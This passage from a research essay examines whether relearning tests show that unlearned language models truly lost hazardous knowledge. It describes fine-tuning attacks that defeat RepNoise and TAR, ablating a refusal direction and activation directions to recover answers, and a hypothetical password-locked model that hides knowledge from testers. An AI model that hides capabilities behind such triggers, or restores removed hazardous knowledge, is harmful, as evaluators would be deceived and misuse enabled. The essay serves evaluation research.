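No filter separates a subject perfectly, and its mistakes bias the result. If the filter misses relevant documents, the reference model can already answer some of the questions and learns the rest quickly, so excess savings come out too low. If it removes too much, the reference model also lacks related knowledge that the unlearned model still has, so excess savings come out too high.

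O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much. Their stronger filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a final training stage. The weaker filter was the same for pretraining, but in the final stage it used a small language model to recheck suspicious documents and removed only 5.0%. A tester could use models trained on data from each filter as references. If excess savings were much larger with the stronger filter's model as the reference, missing background knowledge would be a likely cause.

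The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model. Siddiqui and colleagues could train an image classifier in about three hours on a single graphics card, but a reference language model requires another complete pretraining run. Even the filtering study's 6.9-billion-weight models were not competitive with others of their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public biology test. A second run just to provide a control is hardly realistic for the largest commercial models.

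### When nobody can train a reference

Researchers can use the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues have released instead of training their own. They can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, then retrain both it and a filtered model on the same data. This evaluates the method on that model and subject. It can't establish how much a different model kept, since unlearning may work differently at another size or after longer training.

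Lee and colleagues create a substitute by distilling the unlearned model into a network with random starting weights, which learns the model's behaviour without inheriting its weights. For some unlearning methods, these distilled networks relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation still requires extensive training, but nobody has to label the whole pretraining set, because the unlearned model provides the targets.

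The substitute's quality depends on the model it copies. In the arithmetic task, the RMU model had 62% accuracy on the retained operations and 6.8% on the forgotten ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a model trained to give evenly spread predictions on forgotten material. The student copied from the RMU model resisted relearning less well than the student copied from the other model. If the forgotten knowledge leaks through the copied model's outputs, the student will relearn too quickly and make excess savings look too small. If distillation is too short to pass on the model's general abilities, the student may learn everything slowly and make excess savings look too large.

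A variant called UNDO needs less computation because it adds noise to the unlearned model's weights before distilling, rather than starting from a new model. In the language and arithmetic experiments, its strongest setting matched the resistance of a model trained on filtered data with 60–80% of the computation. Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights, using far less text than the model was pretrained on. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88%. They had shrunk the weights by only a quarter, so the result still contained most of the old model. That may be useful for strengthening unlearning, but the resulting model is a poor substitute for one that never saw the material.

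Invented facts, and news that appeared after a model's release, need no separately trained reference model. For real facts from pretraining, the remaining option is Ebbinghaus's comparison with a similar, unfamiliar poem. The tester teaches the unlearned model some facts it never knew, using the same format and number of examples, and compares the speed with that of relearning the lost facts. Both measurements come from the same weights, so general damage from unlearning should affect them alike. It is hard to find new facts that are otherwise as unfamiliar as the lost ones. Ou and colleagues found that familiarity with a person speeds up learning, so the comparison facts should concern the same people or subjects as the lost ones.

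## Is it the particular fact that returns, or the ability to answer?

Unlearning can damage a model's ability to answer questions as well as its knowledge. The model may start to refuse, write garbled sentences, or stop producing the letter that a multiple-choice test expects. Further training can repair these faults, and the score on the forget set may then rise along with every other score. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, separate the two things an answer needs:

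task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge,

where task alignment is the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular kind of task. The sum is only a loose description, because a model that entirely lacks either one will fail, apart from lucky guesses.

### How repair can uncover a fact

Zheng and colleagues taught a language model the biographies of 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. But when they retrained the model at that point on half of the old questions, it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. Even after the full training on new people, the same retraining brought accuracy on the other half to 96%.

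Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how so much knowledge can disappear from view at once. They also trained a model on invented people, then on new ones, and followed the raw scores (logits) it gave to possible next words. For each old fact a, they split the change in these scores since the start of fine-tuning into two parts:

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t).

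Here c(t) is the average change across all old facts of the same kind, such as hometowns, and v_a(t) is the remainder specific to one fact. When the new people's answers came from a part of the vocabulary that the old facts didn't use, recall of the old facts collapsed. Subtracting c(t) removed the collapse and left only a slow decline. Since c(t) is the same for every hometown, it can't contain the information that one person came from Boston and another from Denver, so the model must have kept that information throughout.

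In OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, recall of old facts at first rose slightly during training on new ones. Palit and colleagues found that training on documents stating facts made the model more likely to continue a sentence with an answer rather than something else. For example, a model might complete "The World Health Organization was founded in" with "Geneva" 40% of the time, "1948" 30% and "1949" 5% (illustrative numbers). Training on unrelated sentences that end in years could move "1948" into first place. If the model had lost the date, the same training would still make it name a year, but it would be no more likely to name 1948 than 1949.

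In both studies, forgetting was a side effect of learning something else. Unlearning targets particular facts, so more of the change may be specific to each fact. Repairing the part of the change that is shared across facts may then restore less.

### How a score can rise without the fact

The scoring of multiple-choice questions can create an apparent recovery. Let q be a question and p the same question printed with four lettered options. Feng and colleagues compare two ways of reading off a model's choice:

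by letter: the ℓ that maximises Pr(ℓ | p),

by text: the answer a that maximises (1/|a|) log Pr(a | q),

where |a| is the answer's length. When they fine-tuned models that had unlearned hazardous biology, accuracy by letter tended to return to the original level. Accuracy by text didn't recover to the same extent, particularly after NPO. The optimised prompt prefix discussed earlier shows a similar gap, with 53.9% accuracy by letter but only 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. If a gain appears only in the letters, the model may simply have become better at choosing letters. It may also know enough to recognise an answer that it can't produce unaided, so the gap doesn't prove that the fact is gone.

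An informal 2026 project tested six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researcher fine-tuned each on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured accuracy on the biology part of WMDP and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. IDK-AP trains a model to reply that it doesn't know, and ILU is added to other unlearning methods. The last column is the change in WMDP accuracy minus the change in MMLU accuracy.

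| Unlearning method | WMDP before and after | MMLU before and after | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% | +44.7 points |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% → 57.8% | 65.3% → 59.4% | +29.7 |
| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 54.6% → 52.8% | +24.3 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% → 44.3% | 54.7% → 57.1% | +14.7 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% → 40.4% | 47.3% → 41.1% | +11.4 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% → 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% | −2.1 |

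The gradient-difference model began at chance on both tests, so it had lost the ability to answer questions on any subject. Mathematics training restored both scores by similar amounts, and the researcher therefore attributes the biology gain to a general improvement. The model may still have retained biology knowledge, because the training could have uncovered biological and other facts alike, but the gain isn't evidence about the forget set in particular.

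Some of the other gains are also doubtful. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, so a model that regains enough competence to exploit such clues could reach 40–50% without recalling any biology. This could explain the scores of both NPO models and IDK-AP, but RMU's 69.5% is well above that range. The two NPO models also wrote incoherent text, which doesn't affect a score based only on the probabilities of the options.

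### Reading the recovered answers

In a separate experiment, the researcher recovered answers without any training. They calculated the average difference between the original and unlearned models' internal activity on forget-set prompts, then removed the direction of this difference from the unlearned model's activity. WMDP accuracy rose from 28.0% to 53.9% for the model unlearned with RMU and from 34.3% to 57.9% for the one unlearned with RMU and ILU, while MMLU accuracy stayed about the same.

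The researcher then had these two models write out answers to questions where their choice had changed, and sorted the answers into three groups. An answer was "genuine" if its reasoning supported the correct option, and a "format artifact" if the model picked the correct option but the text didn't support it. The third group contained explanations that contradicted the choice or made no sense. The researcher used the same three groups to sort answers that had been correct all along.

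| Model and answers | Genuine | Format artifact | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, recovered | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| RMU with ILU, recovered | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| RMU with ILU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40–47% of the recovered answers looked genuine, but the rest were not necessarily guesses. Even among answers that had never changed, only 60–63% passed the same test, whereas the original Llama model gave contradictory answers about 6.7% of the time, so much of the poor reasoning came from lasting damage to the models. The samples were also small. All the percentages are consistent with groups of 30 answers, and at that size the difference between 40% and 63% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. A smaller review of answers after the mathematics training showed a similar pattern, though the researcher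 knew which condition each answer came from.

Refusal seems to have contributed little to the loss of biology accuracy in at least one of these models, RMU with ILU. Removing the direction that controlled its refusals cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but biology accuracy didn't recover, and the confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points.

### Same topic or same sentence form?

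If unlearning damages the ability to produce a certain kind of answer, practice with that kind of answer should help more than reading about the lost subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested this on TOFU. They had Llama-2-7b-chat unlearn ten invented authors, then asked it for the authors' full names, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. They used two relearning sets, one with other questions about the same ten authors and one that asked for the full names of different authors in much the same words as the test questions.

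They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits, d, needed to turn one string into another:

similarity = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|).

The set matched in topic had an average similarity of 0.2349 to the test questions and answers, and the set matched in form had an average of 0.4513. The table gives the share of the lost names that the model produced in one comparison, and the share produced by a reference model trained only on the other 190 authors.

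| Relearning steps | Unlearned model, same topic | Unlearned model, same form | Reference, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The topic set's failure is more striking because it had the advantage of containing the authors' names. One of its answers even places an author in the city that a test question mentions. The form-matched set contained none of the lost names, and its questions came from the retain set, which both models had already been trained on.

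Looking for an explanation, Yoon and colleagues averaged the unlearned model's internal activity over each set of questions and compared the averages using cosine similarity. They did the same with the gradients, which give the direction training on a set would push the weights. On both measures, the form-matched set was much closer to the lost questions than the topic set was. Training on other authors' names therefore moved the model in nearly the same direction as training on the lost names would have.

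They also separated the stock phrases in an answer, such as "The full name of the author is", from the name itself and compared how badly the model predicted each:

loss ratio = loss on the stock phrase / loss on the name.

The ratio rose during unlearning, so the method was suppressing the phrasing more than the name. When the model was given the opening of the answer and had only the name to complete, it got the name right in about 90% of cases, without any relearning.

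These results favour latent retention. The reference model had the same practice and recovered nothing, so neither the training data nor better command of the format could supply the names. The practice restored the model's ability to answer, which let it express names it had kept. The main limits are that there were few authors, so each one counts for ten percentage points, and that the model had learned about them through fine-tuning.

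The tests on pretrained knowledge are less clear. A Llama-2-7b model that had unlearned Harry Potter was trained on trivia about other fictional worlds. GPT-4o then graded its replies to ten Harry Potter questions, and its scores were sometimes higher than before unlearning. Retained facts can't explain a score above the original, so the model had probably also learned to answer trivia questions better.

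Another experiment used a scientific passage from the WMDP forget set. One relearning text kept the passage's sentence structure but replaced the answer words with unrelated ones, and another copied the form of the test questions. Training on the first text restored far more of the model's score, bringing it nearly to the original level after about 24 steps. If the model had only needed practice in answering the test, the second text should have worked better. Recovery here seems to depend on whether the relearning text shares the form of the material the model unlearned.

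The finding also changes the interpretation of BLUR, where text closer in topic appeared to restore more. Yoon and colleagues point out that the relearning sets differed in size, so some models received more updates. When they matched the number of steps and took the best score from each run, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. On Harry Potter, even Lorem Ipsum did about as well as relevant text, though greater fluency alone can raise this score.

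### Paraphrasing before unlearning

As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues varied the sentence form of the forget set. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions, discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another, and applied unlearning to the rest. Average similarity between the form-matched relearning questions and the forget set fell from 0.4513 to 0.2241. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrases, relearning brought back none of the names. Supplying the opening of the answer still revealed 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning, but none later.

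The paraphrases also reduced the damage to other knowledge, because the model needed fewer steps to forget. On a combined measure from 0 to 1, its score on retained authors rose from 0.16 to 0.31, and its score on real authors rose from 0.40 to 0.49. Its score on world facts barely changed. Both scores on retained authors were low, so relearning had a lot of general damage to repair. But the relearning questions kept the old, uniform wording, and a tester who varied them as widely as the paraphrases might recover more.

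### Controls for repair and guessing

To measure general repair, a tester can track accuracy on subjects that the unlearning wasn't meant to affect. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) leaves the biology subjects out of MMLU when it evaluates the unlearning of biology, to exclude related knowledge from the comparison. A steady score doesn't rule out repair, because unlearning can remove harmless knowledge that standard benchmarks don't test, as Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. The control questions should therefore resemble the forget-set questions in form and difficulty.

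Testers should collect free-form answers as well as multiple-choice scores. Feng and colleagues recommend a "cross-format leakage matrix", which shows what a model reveals in each question format. Graders shouldn't know whether a free-form answer comes from before or after relearning, and they should also grade answers that were correct throughout.

A third control applies the same training to the original model. If its score rises too, the data may have taught the subject or improved test-taking. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) used this control with excerpts from the Harry Potter books. After training on 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model came close to the original model's level before that training, but it remained below the original model when both had received the same training. The excerpts could teach the lost material directly, a problem that later studies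 such as Yoon and colleagues' avoid. A flat score for the original model doesn't prove that the data taught nothing, because that model may have little room to improve.

Finally, the tester can add questions in the same style as the real ones but with invented answers that no model could have learned. Any score above chance on these must come from clues in the wording or the options. Deeb and Roger's never-exposed model served the same purpose for birthdays. For WMDP, the invented questions would need to reproduce patterns such as the correct option being the longest.

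### Dividing a 20-point gain

Suppose a tester trains an unlearned model on unrelated text and obtains these scores on four-option questions (all numbers are illustrative):

| Questions and model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, unlearned model | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Untouched subjects, unlearned model | 52% | 60% | +8 |
| Invented answers, unlearned model | 25% | 29% | +4 |
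| Forget set, original model | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The untouched subjects put general repair at 8 points, which leaves

20 − 8 = 12 points

of recovery specific to the forget set. The original model's score didn't change, so there is no sign that the text taught the subject. If it had risen by 3 points, the tester would have to allow for that gain as well, taking care not to subtract the same improvement in test-taking twice.

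The 12 points measure how much more the forget set recovered than other subjects did, not the full amount of retained knowledge, because general repair can also restore access to forget-set facts. Based on the invented questions, better guessing accounts for about 4 points, so up to 16 of the 20 may depend on facts the model had kept. Subtracting both 8 and 4 would count better guessing twice, because it also contributes to the 8-point gain on untouched subjects.

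This arithmetic assumes that repair and guessing add the same number of points on each set of questions. That may be false if the model starts near chance on the forget set but not elsewhere, or if one set's answer options make the correct answer easier to guess. If the model can state the lost facts in its own words in written answers but still can't answer the invented questions, guessing is an unlikely explanation for the 12 points.

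## Does slow relearning show that knowledge is gone?

An unlearned model may relearn slowly, or hardly at all, and still contain the knowledge. Unlearning may have made further training unstable, or damaged the weights so badly that the model learns everything slowly. The tester may have chosen a poor learning rate. Unlearning may also have suppressed each fact separately, so that recovering one doesn't help recover the others.

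Successful and failed relearning runs don't carry equal weight as evidence. Let R_s be relearning with particular settings s, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. If the relearning data D add nothing about the answer Y, then

I(U(θ); Y) ≥ max over s of I(R_s(U(θ), D); Y).

Each relearning run sets a lower limit on how much information remains in the unlearned weights, and the most successful run sets the highest one. One successful run can therefore show that the information survived, even if many others fail. If every run fails, the lower limit stays near zero, which is compatible with any amount of retained information.

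### How training can miss what is there

A simplified picture of gradient descent shows how much the settings matter. Suppose unlearning has pushed the weights away from their old values in a direction where the loss has curvature λ, meaning how quickly its slope changes. With learning rate η, the share of that displacement left after T steps is

(1 − ηλ)^T.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses this formula to explain why relearning reverses some changes slowly. With an illustrative ηλ of 0.01, less than 1% of the displacement is left after 500 steps. With 0.001, 61% is left. With 2.1, each step overshoots and increases the displacement by 10%, so training diverges. The starting weights hold the same information in all three cases.

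A single learning rate also applies to every direction in weight space. It must be low enough to keep training stable in the direction where the loss curves most sharply, but a rate that low may barely move the weights in the flattest directions. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, indicates how severe this problem is. Unlearning that raises the condition number can slow relearning without removing any information.

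Testing only a narrow range of settings can be misleading, as the results for RepNoise show. Rosati and colleagues introduced this defence in *Representation Noising* (2024). It adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material to prevent fine-tuning from restoring harmful abilities. In their own tests, the defence held at some learning rates but was ineffective at slightly higher ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists this sensitivity among the method's notable limitations.

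Deeb and Roger applied their held-out facts test to a model that RepNoise's developers supplied. They divided the developers' dataset into parts with little overlap and searched more learning rates and training lengths than they did for other methods. With the best settings, the model became as accurate as the original model was after fine-tuning. A tester who tried only the settings that RepNoise resists might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

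Another defence failed when the type of fine-tuning changed. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, present TAR, a method for building safeguards that survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. TAR trains the model against a chosen set of fine-tuning attacks. Yet it failed against low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves each large table of weights W fixed and learns a small correction:

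new weights = W + BA,

where B and A are two narrow tables with far fewer numbers than W.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so in principle it could have made the same correction. When full fine-tuning fails and low-rank fine-tuning succeeds, a suitable change to the weights existed, but full fine-tuning didn't find it. Failure with one type of training is therefore weak evidence about what another could achieve. The success of low-rank fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model had kept the answers, though, because the fine-tuning data may have taught them again. Roger expects that developers could add low-rank fine-tuning to the attacks TAR trains against, but he finds it worrying that the protection didn't carry over by itself.

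Testers therefore need to try a range of settings and more than one type of training, and to report how widely they searched. They should search just as widely when they retrain the original model or a reference model. Otherwise, a difference between two models may only reflect how well the settings suited each one.

### Making delay the goal

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, published in 2026, turns slow relearning into a goal of unlearning. The tester retrains the unlearned model on the forget set, notes how far its error is above the final level at each step, and adds up these excesses:

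delay = Σ (error after t steps − final error).

For plain gradient descent on an idealised, bowl-shaped loss, the paper proves that

delay ≤ condition number × (forget-set loss before relearning − final loss).

The proposed method tries to raise both factors on the right. It uses gradient ascent to raise the loss. It also shrinks the weights and adds random noise, which is meant to increase the condition number by moving the network back towards an untrained state. Training on the retain set protects the network's other abilities. Raising an upper limit doesn't guarantee a longer delay, but the method achieved long delays in the paper's experiments on image classifiers.

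Neither factor measures how much information remains. Noise may destroy some of it, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that noise made image classifiers much more resistant to relearning. But noise that only made training harder would also delay relearning. SALUN, an existing method, also had long delays in the 2026 experiments, and it did serious damage. In one test, a classifier had 56.9% accuracy on the retain set after SALUN, compared with 93.0% for a reference network trained without the forget set.

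The effect reversed when the researchers unlearned nudity in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They couldn't train it with plain gradient descent, so they used Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight. Adding gradient ascent and noise to existing methods reduced the delay from 538.0 to 517.2 for ESD and from 530.4 to 506.5 for SALUN. The treated models produced fewer nude images but relearned nudity slightly faster. The researchers attribute the reversal to Adam, which takes relatively larger steps for weights with small gradients and so may partly overcome the uneven curvature that slows plain gradient descent.

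A measure becomes weaker evidence of a property once developers optimise for the measure. For illustration, suppose that after ordinary unlearning, 90% of models that lost the answers relearn slowly, as do 10% of models that only hide them. If erasure and hiding were equally likely beforehand, slow relearning makes erasure 90% likely. Now suppose developers train models to relearn slowly, and the share of models with hidden answers that do so rises to 80%. Slow relearning then makes erasure only 53% likely. Delay may still be a reasonable goal for making misuse harder, but evidence of erasure has to come from tests that the developer didn't optimise for.

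### Comparing models from the same starting point

The delay score also depends on how badly a model performs before relearning begins. If two models each halve their error at every step, but one starts at 80% error and the other at 40%, their errors add up to delays of 1.6 and 0.8, even though they learn at the same rate. A fair comparison of two unlearning methods therefore needs models with equal accuracy on the forget set before relearning.

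*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* makes such a comparison for minor component unlearning, or MCU. The method starts from a model's principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the model's internal activity varies along them. Existing unlearning methods mostly change the few directions with the greatest variation, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. The paper derives an approximate rule for a direction with variance σ² after T relearning steps:

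share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where c is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change in one direction, it has reversed only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. MCU therefore shifts the changes into low-variance directions.

The table compares the same unlearning method with and without MCU, using accuracy on WMDP questions before and after relearning. The matched rows come from saved copies that had almost the same accuracy before relearning.

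| Subject | Comparison | Without MCU | With MCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Main experiment | 20.2% → 37.2% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| Cybersecurity | Matched start | 23.6% → 38.9% | 23.9% → 32.6% |
| Biology | Main experiment | 22.1% → 29.7% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Biology | Matched start | 23.2% → 29.6% | 22.8% → 25.4% |

In the main cybersecurity experiment, the model without MCU gained 11.3 points more than the model with it, partly because the model without MCU started from a low score. Guessing scores 25% on these questions, so a model at 20.2% tends to avoid the correct answer and can gain almost five points just by losing that tendency. When starting scores are matched, the difference falls to 6.6 points for cybersecurity and stays at 4.0 for biology. MCU still has an advantage after matching, but the held-out sets contained only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions.

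Matching makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it can't show that MCU removed more information. The paper's explanation is that relearning is slow to reverse changes in low-variance directions. It also says that training examples pull the weights inconsistently along those directions, so even long training on related facts may not undo the changes. Both points could be true even if the model had kept every answer.

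A different attack further supports the result. The researchers trained each unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal activity on the accessible facts, then tested it on the held-out ones. Accuracy on cybersecurity rose from 25.2% to 58.6% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, but only from 25.8% to 28.7% for the one unlearned with MCU. If the answers are still in the MCU model's weights, two quite different procedures failed to recover them.

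### Slower than a model that never knew

A reference model helps to interpret slow relearning, but an unlearned model can be slower than its reference. In *UNO*, the researchers made image generators stop producing either the handwritten digit 1 or faces labelled male. They then trained each generator on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps and did the same with a reference trained only on the retain set. They scored the result as

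relative recovery = change in the unlearned model / change in the reference,

where each change is in the share of generated images that belong to the forgotten class. A score near 1 is what one would expect if the unlearned model had kept nothing and could learn as fast as the reference.

| Unlearning method | Digit 1 | Male faces |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.270 | 1.357 |
| UNO-S, a faster variant | 0.288 | 1.529 |
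| Gradient surgery | 0.288 | 1.329 |
| Feature unlearning | 0.261 | 1.443 |
| Alternating gradient ascent and descent | 0.315 | not reported |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | not reported |

The paper concludes that the generators truly forgot the digit but kept information about male faces. The conclusion about the digit is weaker. Erasure alone should make a model relearn about as slowly as the reference, but these generators were much slower, so something else must have slowed them. That other factor could also have hidden retained information.

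Gradient ascent shows the danger most clearly, because it ruined the generator and yet its score of 0.000 looks like the most complete forgetting in the table. On a measure of image quality where lower is better, the model went from 20.7 to 612.3 after gradient ascent. UNO scored 21.8 on this measure, so general damage of this kind doesn't explain its slow relearning. UNO may still have left a more specific obstacle to producing the digit 1.

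The scores above 1 for faces suggest retention, but they come from single runs with 128 generated images per measurement. All four scores also share one reference run. If that run recovered unusually little, it would have raised all four, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent comparisons would be.

### Old facts against new ones

A tester can check whether a model relearns slowly because it learns everything slowly by teaching it comparable facts it never knew. Suppose, for illustration, that an unlearned model needs 600 steps to relearn the lost facts, while a reference model never exposed to them needs 500. On raw speed, the unlearned model appears to have kept nothing, and its excess savings are −20%. But it needs 1,800 steps to learn a matched set of new facts, while the reference again needs 500. The unlearned model is therefore a slow learner in general, but it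 relearns the lost facts three times as fast as it learns new ones.

Murre and Chessa's assumption of proportional growth shows why this comparison works. Let M be the memory strength needed to answer correctly, f the fraction that survived unlearning, and ν the model's present learning speed. Then

old facts: M(1 − f)/ν steps,

new facts: M/ν steps.

Dividing the first by the second gives 1 − f, and the learning speed cancels out. Here the ratio is 600/1,800, so f is two thirds.

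This calculation requires the old and new facts to be equally hard to learn. The reference can check this, because it has never seen either set. If it learns one set faster, the tester can correct for the difference:

corrected savings = 1 − (old/new steps for the unlearned model) / (old/new steps for the reference).

| Unlearned model, old and new | Reference, old and new | Corrected savings | Likely interpretation |
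|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 1,800 | 500 and 500 | 67% | Something useful for the old facts survived |
| 1,800 and 1,800 | 500 and 500 | 0% | No sign of retention, only slow learning |
| 600 and 1,800 | 250 and 750 | 0% | The old facts were simply easier |
| 900 and 600 | 500 and 500 | −50% | Something obstructs the old facts in particular |

The tester should teach the old and new facts to separate copies of the unlearned model. If one copy learned both sets in turn, the first round of training could repair general damage and make the second set look easier to learn. Both sets should cover the same subject, not only to match familiarity but also because the disturbance from RMU would largely not affect new facts about something else. Invented answers about familiar subjects would work, provided the model can't infer them. The tester should also find the best learning rate for each set separately.

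Obstacles that affect only the old facts remain a problem. A model trained on wrong answers may have to unlearn a false date before it can give the true one, but it has no false date to unlearn for a new fact. Corrected savings of zero could then mean that retained information sped up relearning as much as the obstacle slowed it. A positive result is more informative, though like excess savings, it may reflect a remaining skill rather than the answer itself.

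However, this control trains the model directly on each lost fact, so it can detect facts that the model hides separately, which Deeb and Roger's test could miss. If removing the block on each fact takes less training than learning a new one, the model will still recover the old facts faster than it learns new ones.

### Knowledge behind a password

Even a wide search with good controls could miss information that is hidden well enough. In an online discussion of his work with Deeb, Roger imagined an unlearning method that fine-tuning can't undo. A developer uses it to make a model withhold hazardous information unless the prompt contains a password. Someone without the password can't extract the information, even with full access to the weights. The information is still in the model, because the password brings it back, but a relearning test would not detect it.

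The knowledge in this case is not erased under the definition, because the weights still depend on the answers and I(U(θ); Y) is therefore above zero. But it is hard to extract in practice, like the contents of an encrypted file. A password of 20 random letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities, far too many to try. Relearning tests can detect only what someone can extract with a feasible amount of work, whereas the definition covers everything the weights contain.

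Roger doubts that developers can protect a model this well. He considers robustness to fine-tuning hopeless against an attacker with full access and decent resources, and he expects that even a modest effort to find new attacks would succeed. He thinks this weakness makes the held-out facts test possible. If developers overcame it, he would also worry about models without a password, because the same method might leave the information in their weights with no password to reveal it.

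A developer could use the thought experiment to check the test itself by building a model with some answers locked behind a password and giving it to testers without the password. If the testers recovered nothing, their failure to recover anything from other models made the same way would not be evidence of erasure. The developer might then do better to distil the model into a fresh network using only prompts without the password, so that the new network never sees the locked answers.

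## What relearning speed says about belief after a model is trained to assert something else

Training on wrong answers, one of the unlearning methods Deeb and Roger tested, teaches a model to assert a new claim in place of the old one. Developers do something similar when they update an outdated fact, as do researchers when they implant a false one. If a little further training then brings back the original answer, it may seem that the model believed that answer all along and only asserted the new one.

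Call the original answer P and the trained-in answer Q. To judge whether the return to P is fast, the tester needs a third answer, R, which is of the same kind but which the model never gave. If P is 1948 as the founding year of the World Health Organization, Q and R might be 1951 and 1953. The tester makes two copies of the model that now asserts Q, then trains one copy to answer P and the other to answer R, using the same wording and the same number of examples. If the copies need T_P and T_R steps,

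return advantage = 1 − T_P / T_R.

With hypothetical values of 20 and 80 steps, the advantage is 75%. Both copies start from the same weights and have to overcome Q, so general slowness in learning affects them equally, as in the control that teaches an unlearned model new facts.

Part of this advantage may be visible before any training. Let g be the gap between the model's raw score for Q and its score for the target answer, and let r be the average rate at which training closes that gap. Then

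T_P / T_R = (g_P / g_R) × (r_R / r_P).

Suppose the model gives Q a probability of 0.99, P a probability of 0.001 and R a probability of 0.0001. The gap between Q and each of the others, measured as the natural logarithm of the probability ratio, is about 6.9 for P and 9.2 for R. If training closed both gaps at the same rate, T_P would be three quarters of T_R. If T_P is instead one quarter of T_R, training closed P's gap three times as fast as R's. The tester could have calculated the gaps from the model's probabilities before retraining, so only the difference in rates is new information.

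Three accounts of the model's state make different predictions. The model may have a suppressed belief in P, it may have really changed its belief to Q, or it may be in between, with some tendencies that go with believing P and some that go with believing Q.

| State of the model | Speed of P compared with R | Held-out facts after retraining others to P | Tasks that use the fact indirectly, before retraining |
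|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed belief in P | P much faster | Return to P | Often fit P, especially under scrutiny |
| Real revision to Q | About equal, unless something else favours P | No return to P beyond guessing | Fit Q |
| In-between belief | P faster for some kinds of question | Return for some kinds of question | Fit P in some settings and Q in others |

### Support from other knowledge

A model may relearn P faster because P fits what else it knows. If a model still knows that the World Health Organization turned fifty in 1998, a founding date of 1948 is consistent with that knowledge, while 1953 contradicts it. P would then be easier to relearn even if the training on Q had removed every trace of the original date.

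Such support can matter a lot when a model is trained to accept a false fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained language models to accept 24 false claims of varying plausibility. The training tended to work better when the original model gave the false answer a higher probability, with r² values near 0.6 on most of their measures. An R that contradicts the model's other knowledge should be harder to teach for the same reason.

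Arbitrary facts control for support from the model's other knowledge. A tester can invent people, draw three birth years for each at random, and use them as P, Q and R. That knowledge then gives no reason to favour one year over another. If, for illustration, the return advantage is 75% for real facts and 25% for invented ones, support from other knowledge could account for up to 50 points of the difference. However, the tester must first teach P by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's corrected birthdays result suggests that facts taught this way may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so the remaining 25% could understate the advantage a pretrained answer would have.

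Support from other knowledge may also be more than a nuisance. If everything the model knows about the World Health Organization still supports 1948, its change in belief was shallow. Slocum and colleagues tried to avoid this by generating training documents for each false claim from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true. When they made the documents more varied, the models' direct answers hardly changed, but the claims had much more influence on indirect reasoning. Training on such documents should leave less support for P than training on a single sentence would, and so a smaller return advantage.

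### The trained-in answer can return too

Once the model asserts P again, the tester can retrain it to assert Q. Suppose Q took 100 steps the first time, the return to P takes 20, and the return to Q takes 15 (illustrative numbers). If the quick return to P showed that the model had believed P while asserting Q, the quick return to Q would show that it had believed Q while asserting P, so it would always have believed the answer it wasn't giving. A simpler explanation is that both rounds of training left traces in the weights, which made both answers easier to relearn. Relearning speed would then reflect training history, much as Ebbinghaus's savings reflected which poems he had studied, regardless of his opinion of them.

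R has no such history, so comparing P with R can't separate the effect of former belief from that of practice. With invented facts, the tester can at least teach P before Q for half the people and Q before P for the rest. A stronger control would give R a history in which the model produced the answer without believing it.

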